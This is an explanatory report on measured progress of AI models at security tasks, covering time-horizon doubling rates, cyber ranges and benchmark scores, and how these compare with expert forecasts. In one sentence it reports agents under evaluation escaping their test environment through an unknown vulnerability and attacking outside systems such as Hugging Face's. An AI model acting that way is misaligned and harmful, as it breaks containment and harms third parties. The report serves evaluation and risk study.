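# How fast AI is improving at security tasks, and how experts have judged the pace

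## What is measured, and whose judgement it is compared with

Several research groups now measure how well AI systems do computer-security work, such as finding, exploiting and fixing weaknesses in software. They repeat the measurements as new models come out, which gives a rate of progress. Security professionals, forecasters and officials have separately recorded what they expected of the same systems, or how fast they thought the systems were improving. Comparing these judgements with the measured rate is difficult, partly because that rate has changed a great deal in a short time.

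The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, meaning those among the most capable in existence at the time. It tracks the length of security task that a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need for the same task. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two later OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network the institute had built, in every run they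 completed.

### Which tasks count as security work

Most of the work starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner did not intend. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, divides the handling of vulnerabilities into four tasks. Discovery means reporting a real vulnerability without being told where it is. Validation means correctly confirming or rejecting a suspected flaw and, if it is real, producing a demonstration. Patching means writing a fix that removes the cause without breaking the program. The fourth task is judging proposed patches, including wrong ones that pass the program's tests. Patching mainly helps defenders, while the other three skills are useful to both attackers and defenders.

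An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for example to read private files. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps), reported zero-days in real software as early as 2024.

Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a sequence in which the attacker picks a target, finds a way in, keeps that access and only then steals data or destroys systems. A model can be very good at finding flaws and still fail partway through this sequence. The report's evidence, as of its publication in February 2026, was that agents lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple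 errors. Lbath and colleagues' assessment ends once a system has proved that a vulnerability is real, so it does not cover the rest of the attack.

Defenders have tasks besides patching, such as spotting an intrusion in progress, and tests cover these less well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* objects that tests of offence alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. A rising score on such tests is therefore evidence about attackers' tools, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

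In biology, the comparable tests cover laboratory knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Bengio and colleagues warn that such scores are weak evidence of how much the risk has grown, since anyone trying to build a weapon also faces material obstacles. This report includes biology alongside cybersecurity only because experts have forecast AI results on a test of this kind and researchers can check the forecasts.

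### How the tests work

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle that a player solves by recovering a hidden string of text. Human hackers have long competed on these. The puzzles vary enormously in difficulty, so a result means little unless one knows which puzzles were used. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

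A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack without endangering anyone. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and the model has to reach a protected internal database and take data from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the range has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and that progress is scored by milestone. Models can therefore earn partial scores, which is useful while none can finish. Ranges also reveal weaknesses that short puzzles hide. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for instance, the models varied widely from one run to the next and left warning signs when the simulated machines had defences.

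The result on either format depends on the token budget and the scaffold, both of which the testers choose. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write during an attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates task lengths, and up to 100 million on its ranges. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. On "The Last Ones" it was a standard agent loop, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the outcome before acting again, with a set of ordinary security tools. A better scaffold or a larger budget can raise the same model's score. AISI keeps both modest so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that its figures understate what the models can do.

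Converting scores into task lengths requires knowing how long the tasks take people. A human baseline is a time or score that people achieved. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. A June 2025 study by the independent researcher Sean Peters put the doubling time at roughly five months. His later *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed among that study's limitations its heavy reliance on AI-assisted estimates of human times instead of timed professionals.

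Tests also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from another. Mythos Preview reached this point on the longest tasks in AISI's suite. It solved all six of the tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, every time. After that, the suite could show that a model was at least that good, but not how much better it was.

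The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A rate measured at the frontier is therefore also a rough guide, with a delay, to what people can use without any company's permission.

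### From doubling times to yearly growth

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. The rate has to be stated because a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time will complete only shorter ones 80% of the time. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

If the horizon grows by the same proportion every month, it follows the formula

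h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time in months. Setting t to 12 gives the growth in one year, 2^(12/D). Small differences in D have large effects, because D sits in the exponent. The table applies the formula to AISI's two estimates and to two from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported.

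| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 18.5 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34.4 times |

Whether the doubling time is 8 months or 4.7 months matters a good deal to an organisation planning its defences. Progress from a model with a horizon of 16 minutes to one that can handle a full working day of eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. That would take a little over three years at 8 months per doubling and slightly under two at 4.7 months.

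The formula also shows that errors in the human times distort the doubling time, D, only if the proportional error changes with task length. If every task takes people twice as long as the testers assumed, h0 doubles but D stays the same. Errors that vary with length are a real concern because timing professionals on day-long tasks is expensive and the long tasks tend to have the fewest baselines.

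AISI fits the curve to past results and states that it is "not a future prediction". When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 landed above the curve, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* presented them as having overtaken a projection. They had exceeded a trend fitted to earlier results. Showing that they also exceeded experts' expectations would require evidence of what experts expected.

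### Forecasts, survey answers and remarks

That evidence comes in three forms, and people tend to lump them together as "perception" or "what experts think".

A forecast, in the strict sense, names a quantity and a date. "The best model will solve at least half the tasks in this benchmark by the end of next year" is a forecast if everybody agrees beforehand on the benchmark and the test conditions. When the date arrives, the forecast is right or wrong, and if the forecaster gave a probability, the size of the error can be measured. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance gets a penalty of 0.64, and one who gave it 70% gets 0.09. Over many questions, these penalties separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Superforecasters are generalists,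 often with no background in the subject, who earned the name through a documented record of accurate predictions, scored this way in forecasting tournaments.

Survey answers usually record attitudes. The World Economic Forum asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their answers show how confident they were and how confidence varied by region, but no test result could show that a respondent who felt unprepared was mistaken. The same is true of questions about whether AI is moving "too fast" or whether a risk is "high". But when a survey question includes a number and a date, the answers are forecasts.

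Remarks are even less precise. After the December result, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". The people who built the range were therefore surprised, but it is unclear by how much, because "a lot longer" could mean six months or three years. Official statements often have the same limitation. The title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), conveys a judgement about pace but gives no rate.

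Only forecasts can be scored, so a claim that "experts underestimated AI" needs forecasts as evidence. Survey answers and remarks are useful mainly for showing what people believed and worried about at a given time.

### Test scores, real software and harm

"Capability" is equally vague, since it can mean a test score, success on software that people use, or damage done in the world.

In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. The organisers could calculate that percentage because they knew how many they had planted. In real software nobody knows how many flaws there are, but one can count how many of a system's reports hold up, as Lbath and colleagues do. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings that they assessed. The 14-point difference between the two percentages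 doesn't show that AI improved, because the 77% measures how many of the planted vulnerabilities a system found, while the 90.6% measures how often a system's reports were right.

Test conditions can also be more favourable to a model than real ones. The OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy, the range in AISI's December report, had their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how it behaves in use.

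Harm is the hardest of the three to measure. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection or something else, and attackers rarely disclose their tools. The evidence can also change abruptly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

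Many disputes about pace compare a judgement about one of these things with a measurement of another, as in the argument over whether AI has made attacks faster. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for web browsers within hours of seeing the public fix, which suggests that defenders have lost most of the time they used to have. Lbath and colleagues also examined the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Quick exploitation is not new. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 British assessment that most exploits of this kind were widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch. A researcher who has watched the demonstration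 and an analyst who works from the catalogue could therefore disagree completely about the pace without either having the facts wrong. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more severe findings, or that attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture, but the public records do not show which explanation is right.

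## Doubling times from task-length studies

Peters, Lyptus Research and AISI all calculated their doubling times using a method that METR, a research non-profit, had developed for software engineering. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear, and proposed measuring models by how long people take to do the same tasks. On their software tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

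### From test results to a time horizon

Researchers collect tasks that range from very short to very long, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. Ideally they time experts, but they can also ask experts for an estimate or look up how quickly teams solved the same puzzle in a competition. Each model then attempts every task, preferably several times, and the researchers record which attempts succeeded.

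A typical model solves nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, with mixed results in between. To summarise this pattern, the researchers fit a curve giving the probability of success at each task length. Peters traces the curve to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In that theory, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR's idea was to use human completion time as a proxy for difficulty.

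The curve is easiest to write in terms of odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, or logit(p). A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.386. The curve is then

logit(p) = β(log2 h50 − log2 t)

where t is the length of the task, h50 is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the slope. Because log2 counts doublings, the bracket is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. A task half as long as h50 has log-odds of β, and a task twice as long has log-odds of −β. With a large β, the model goes from reliable to hopeless over a narrow range of lengths. With a small β, length makes little difference.

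Fitting the curve means finding the h50 and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The 80% horizon follows by setting logit(p) to 1.386 and solving for the length:

log2 h80 = log2 h50 − 1.386/β

With β = 1, the 50% horizon is 2.6 times the 80% horizon. METR's software curve is flatter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), an analysis that builds on METR's results, gives the 50% horizon as five times the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.6. A model with this slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. It would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and about 23% of four-hour tasks.

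AISI's 80% horizons therefore aren't directly comparable with Lyptus's 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 80 minutes if success rates on security tasks fell with task length as steeply as they do on METR's tasks, which they may not.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The fit should include only models that were among the best when they came out, because a cheap, weaker model released later would pull the line down even though the frontier had not moved.

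AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can serve as an example. Eight months on, a doubling time of 8 months gives

16 × 2^(8/8) = 32 minutes

and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives

16 × 2^(8/4.7) ≈ 52 minutes.

This example illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for any model. Two rates are hard to tell apart over a short period because the uncertainty about a single model is larger than the gap between 32 and 52. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range is 4.7 times the bottom. Even after two years, the two rates would give about 2 hours and 9 hours, a difference of only a factor of 4.3. Estimating a rate therefore takes several models spread over a long enough time.

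### Peters's 2025 study

Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work himself, assembled 552 tasks from five collections. There were 362 terminal tasks, in which the model writes or completes a command that takes an expert between a second and a few minutes. The other 190 were capture-the-flag puzzles from school, university and international competitions, and the hardest took the fastest team 25 hours. Each model had one attempt at each task, and on the puzzles it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times, depending on the collection.

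He fitted the trend through seven models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models of 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

Six minutes looks low compared with METR's software results, probably in part because of how Peters set the human times. For the international puzzles, he used the time at which the first team submitted a correct answer, and he based his estimates for the other puzzles on those times. A reader objected that this measures the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Peters (2025) agreed and thought it could explain a significant part of the gap.

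A live competition in March 2025 produced a much longer horizon. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an event in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge and two AI teams entered four agents between them. The 50% horizon was about an hour of a median participant's effort. (The chart's caption refers to the top 1% of human teams, so this "median" participant may have been a strong one.) An hour is ten times six minutes, or 3.3 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is more than 16 months of progress, but the two studies were only about three months apart. Differences in the human times may not explain the whole gap. Teams in a competition have good reason to get the most out of their agents, whereas Peters limited how often his models could use their tools.

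Underestimating every human time by the same factor would not change Peters's doubling time, but the underestimate probably grew with task length. He timed some of the shortest tasks himself and relied on elite teams for the long ones, so the long tasks may be labelled too short in comparison. Suppose the labelled length grows as the true length to the power c, where c is slightly less than 1. Each true doubling then counts as c doublings, so a true doubling time of D is measured as D/c. With c = 0.9, a true doubling time of 4.5 months would be measured as 5 months.

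Other errors could instead make progress look faster than it was. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, which would have this effect if newer models had seen more of the answers. During his own tests, he caught models searching the web for published solutions and restricted their network access.

The results were also noisy. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributes mainly to chance, since each model attempted each task only once and relatively few tasks took longer than ten minutes. The straight line fits the seven models closely (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but seven points over five and a half years are too few to show whether the pace changed.

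### Lyptus Research's 2026 study

In late 2025 Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, announced an extension to address some of these weaknesses. Peters wrote that they would pay a security expert for time estimates and run each model three to five times. They would also add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two collections built on real software vulnerabilities, because all the longer tasks in the first study came from competitions.

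The Lyptus study's design is very similar to Peters's. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, it drew its tasks from the five collections Peters had used, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the task lengths. Because the sources overlap, the Lyptus result is better read as an improved version of Peters's measurement than as independent confirmation of it.

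Lyptus tested 15 models on 291 tasks. The two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. Both were above the trend lines for 2019 onwards and for 2024 onwards, so even the faster trend, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, underestimated the newest models.

For the period since 2019, Peters's doubling time is five months and Lyptus's is 9.8 months, and much of the difference comes from GPT-2. The Decoder reports that GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds in Lyptus's data. Extending Peters's trend back 67 months from six minutes, at five months per doubling, gives a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than any task he used. Going from 0.03 seconds to six minutes takes more than 13 doublings, while going from 30 seconds to three hours takes between eight and nine.

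Neither value for GPT-2 is a very useful measure of hacking ability. GPT-2 could not use tools, and Peters gave it a score of zero on every puzzle. In both studies, only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 lie between GPT-2 and the models of 2024, so a doubtful value for GPT-2 affects the slope of the whole trend line. Lyptus's estimate for models released since 2024 avoids this problem and is the better guide to the recent pace.

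### AISI's two estimates

AISI's suite has 95 self-contained tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The tasks test skills including reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and exploiting weaknesses in websites. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but some of it could be instability in the estimate, since AISI fitted the trend to few models in February and even fewer in November.

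To test how much the result depended on any one model, AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The earlier estimate of 8 months is well outside this range, so no single model can account for the change.

Those fits all used the same tasks and the same human times, so the check does not test the choice of tasks. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed people on few of them. A model that can solve 80% of all the day-long security tasks one might reasonably set would have about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of being able to solve all of a random six. Repeating the six tasks many times would not remove this uncertainty, which is about how well they represent other day-long tasks.

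This matters most for Mythos Preview, which had a perfect score on these six, and for GPT-5.5, which solved five of them every time under the token cap and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The fit needs failures to locate the 50% point. When there are hardly any, horizons of two days and two months fit the results almost equally well.

AISI estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times, which gave very wide bands for these two models. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the scale on AISI's chart runs up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task.

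The release dates are also somewhat inexact, because results can rise without a new model coming out. AISI first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received another that did better.

Both of AISI's estimates predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026. In July, AISI used the same suite to compare open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's December results come from a cyber range, a type of test it had excluded from its time-horizon estimates because it had only two ranges at the time. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress from late 2024 to early 2026 and does not cover the GPT-6 models that solved Zero Energy.

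The table compares the set-ups, with METR's software study as a reference.

| Study | Tasks | Human times | Limit per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues (software) | RE-Bench, HCAST and 66 shorter tasks | Timed experts | – | About 110 minutes at 50% (o3) | About 7 months since 2019 |
| Peters | 552, from five collections | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 15 or 25 tool uses on puzzles | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of 2025) | About 5 months since 2019 |
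| Lyptus Research | 291, from seven collections | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI | 95 | More than a third timed, the rest estimated | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months (November 2025), then 4.7 since late 2024 |

### What a larger token budget changes

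Lyptus and AISI use similarly small token budgets. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. That is nearly 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling.

There is reason to treat the 10.5-hour figure with caution. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. Because the model's earlier successes still counted, the second try could raise its score but not lower it, even if the extra tokens made no difference.

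Retrying could have a large effect. If failures were pure chance, a second try would raise the success rate to 50% on tasks where a single try works 29% of the time. With METR's slope, those tasks are 2.8 times as long as the original horizon, so a horizon of 3.1 hours would become almost 9. In practice a model tends to fail at the same tasks again, so the effect must have been smaller, but probably not zero. The summary also gives the length of the longest task as 6.8 hours. A horizon of 10.5 hours would then be longer than any task Lyptus tested, and would depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond that length.

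Budgets clearly matter, since AISI found that without its cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

The cap also distorts the doubling time if it holds back newer models more or less than older ones. If more tokens stretched every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. If so, a fixed cap would make progress look slower than it is. The Lyptus researchers also took their GPT-5.3 Codex result as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress, but a result for one model can't show that newer models gain more than older ones.

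Without the cap, however, part of the measured progress would come from testers spending more on each attempt, and that part would be hard to separate from improvement in the models.

### The slope problem

Two series of models can improve equally fast and still have very different doubling times, because the doubling time also depends on β, the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer.

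Suppose that each month brings models whose log-odds of success are higher by δ on tasks of every length. After m months,

logit(p) = a + δm − β log2 t

where a sets the starting level. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, so

log2 h50 = (a + δm)/β

This grows by δ/β doublings a month, and the doubling time is therefore

D = β/δ

If δ = 0.2, the horizon doubles every 5 months when β = 1 and every 2.5 months when β = 0.5. In both cases, if today's best model solves a certain task half the time, the best model five months from now will solve it 73% of the time. After a year, however, the horizon has grown about 5-fold with β = 1 and 28-fold with β = 0.5. On a flat curve, a task twice as long is only slightly harder, so a small improvement greatly increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

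In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated language models' output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. An output counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The doubling time for task length was 2.7 months, shorter than any of the security estimates. Yet success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from roughly 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

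An earlier version of the same work, which Clark quotes, described progress over those months as a move from tasks of 3 to 4 hours to tasks of a week, at a 50% success rate. That sounds much more dramatic than a rise in success rate from 60% to 70%, but the two descriptions are compatible because task length has little effect on success here. Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, compared with 0.6 per doubling on METR's software tasks. At that rate, a model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would have an 80% horizon of about one second.

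Rearranging the formula to δ = β/D gives the monthly improvement in log-odds. For the work tasks it is 0.08/2.7, or about 0.03. For METR's software tasks, with a doubling time of seven months, it is 0.6/7, or about 0.085. Models therefore improved nearly three times as fast on the software tasks, even though their horizon there took more than twice as long to double. The tasks and scoring differ too much for the exact ratio to mean much, but comparing only the doubling times would suggest that progress was faster on the work tasks.

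The same uncertainty affects the security figures, because AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is compatible with quite different changes in success rates. If the best model solves a task half the time, the best model a year later would solve it 82% of the time with METR's slope of 0.6 and 93% of the time with a slope of 1, so an attack tool would fail more than twice as often with the lower slope.

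The slope can also change from one generation of models to the next. If it stays constant, the 80% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and both double at the same rate. If it changes, the doubling time depends on which success level the researchers choose. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both levels, which is consistent with a constant slope. AISI's tasks are too short to show how sharply the reliability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 drops on longer ones, so their slopes are as uncertain as their horizons.

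### METR's software results as a check

AISI compared its own rate with one it calculated from METR's software data. For the 80% horizon of frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards, it obtained a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months and considerably shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period since 2019. The rate since 2024 is therefore faster than the long-run rate in software, as it is in Lyptus's security data.

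A peculiar choice of puzzles at AISI can't explain the agreement, because METR uses different tasks and different human times. But the two results aren't fully independent, since the organisations tested many of the same models and security work draws heavily on programming. A company that trains a model to write better code will probably also make it better at finding flaws in code. Peters made a similar point about his own results, suggesting that both trends follow the same developments in the industry, such as larger models, better algorithms and longer reasoning.

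The two organisations also use the same method, so an error common to both sets of tasks would make both doubling times wrong. Such an error could arise, for instance, because it is hard to establish how long people take on very long tasks. The agreement between the doubling times makes it unlikely that the 4.7-month figure is peculiar to AISI's suite, but it is much weaker evidence that the method measures security ability correctly.

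*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares models without using the time tasks take humans. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single scale and fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, which supports AISI's finding of a jump. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. At AISI's rate that would be about half a doubling, a smaller lead than AISI implied when it described both models as "substantially" above the trend. Time horizons can't settle this disagreement, because GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

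## Scores on cybersecurity benchmarks over time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Researchers can compare two models' scores without knowing how long the tasks take people, which is the weakest part of the time-horizon studies. Scores also show how often a model succeeds, which a doubling time does not.

Scores can miss progress before a model solves a task, as well as after a test is saturated. A model that nearly solves a task gets the same zero as one that makes no headway. Scores also change when testers improve the scaffold, allow more attempts or leave out some of the tasks. Two published scores can be safely compared only when the set-ups match, which they often don't.

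### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover areas including cryptography, web security, reverse engineering and forensics. The fastest human teams took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. A model solves a task if it submits the correct hidden string or the string appears in the output of its commands, and the main score gives no credit for partial progress.

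In the 2024 tests, each model had one attempt of up to 15 steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, seven (17.5%), and the weakest of the eight models solved two. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, so the harder tasks did not distinguish between the models.

To learn more from the failures, Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. The models ranked differently on these questions. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved only 10% of the full tasks, but it scored highest on the smaller questions, with 46.8%.

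The best score rose from 35% at the end of 2024 to 82% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 had been 62%. The 82% matches the result that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% in February 2026, about 18 months after the benchmark's launch, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated.

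Anthropic has published three different scores for Opus 4.5. It reported 82% in November, when it ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and 79% in February, when it ran 37. *Section 3*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 test report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists 89% on 35 tasks. Anthropic left out tasks that were difficult to run, and it may also have changed other parts of the set-up. Since the scores for this one model differ by up to ten points, small differences between published scores may not mean much.

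The number of attempts affects scores even more. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks with ten attempts at each and 60% with one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved only 35.9% with ten attempts. If the 35% from the end of 2024 also came from a generous set-up, models improved more during 2025 than the rise from 35% to 82% suggests.

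### Why percentage points mislead near the ceiling

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best Cybench score rose by 47 percentage points, or 3.9 a month. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, on the same 37 tasks, it rose by 14 points in about three months, or 4.7 a month. Although the monthly rates are similar, the later gain started much closer to the maximum score and cut the failure rate by two thirds, from 21% to 7%.

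Log-odds, which the time-horizon studies use for their curves, take this into account. Two gains of ten points can then be very different in size:

| Score | Gain in points | Failure rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 50% to 40% | 0.41 |
| 89% to 99% | 10 | 11% to 1% | 2.50 |

For Cybench in 2025, the monthly gain in log-odds was

(1.52 − (−0.62))/12 ≈ 0.18

and for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 it was

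(2.59 − 1.32)/3 ≈ 0.42.

Measured in log-odds, the later improvement was more than twice as fast. But this result rests on one pair of models from one company, and log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in scores near 100%. With 37 tasks, solving one more raises the log-odds by about 0.1 if the score is 50%, and by about 0.5 if it is 93%.

A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. As with AISI's six longest tasks, a model with a perfect score could still fail similar tasks outside the test. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, but a model able to solve only 92% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

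### CyberGym

Competition puzzles are artificial, so later benchmarks use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. It must then write an input that crashes the program. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which is good evidence that it triggered the right flaw.

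The benchmark appeared in June 2025. A later version of the paper reports a score of 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best result without extended reasoning. On a random subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

Later scores come mainly from Anthropic. The table combines its Cybench results with CyberGym scores from the *CyberGym* section of the Mythos Preview report's summary. All the scores are for one attempt per task.

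| Model | Release | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | 28.9%, spending at most $2 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% to 89% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% to 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 83% |

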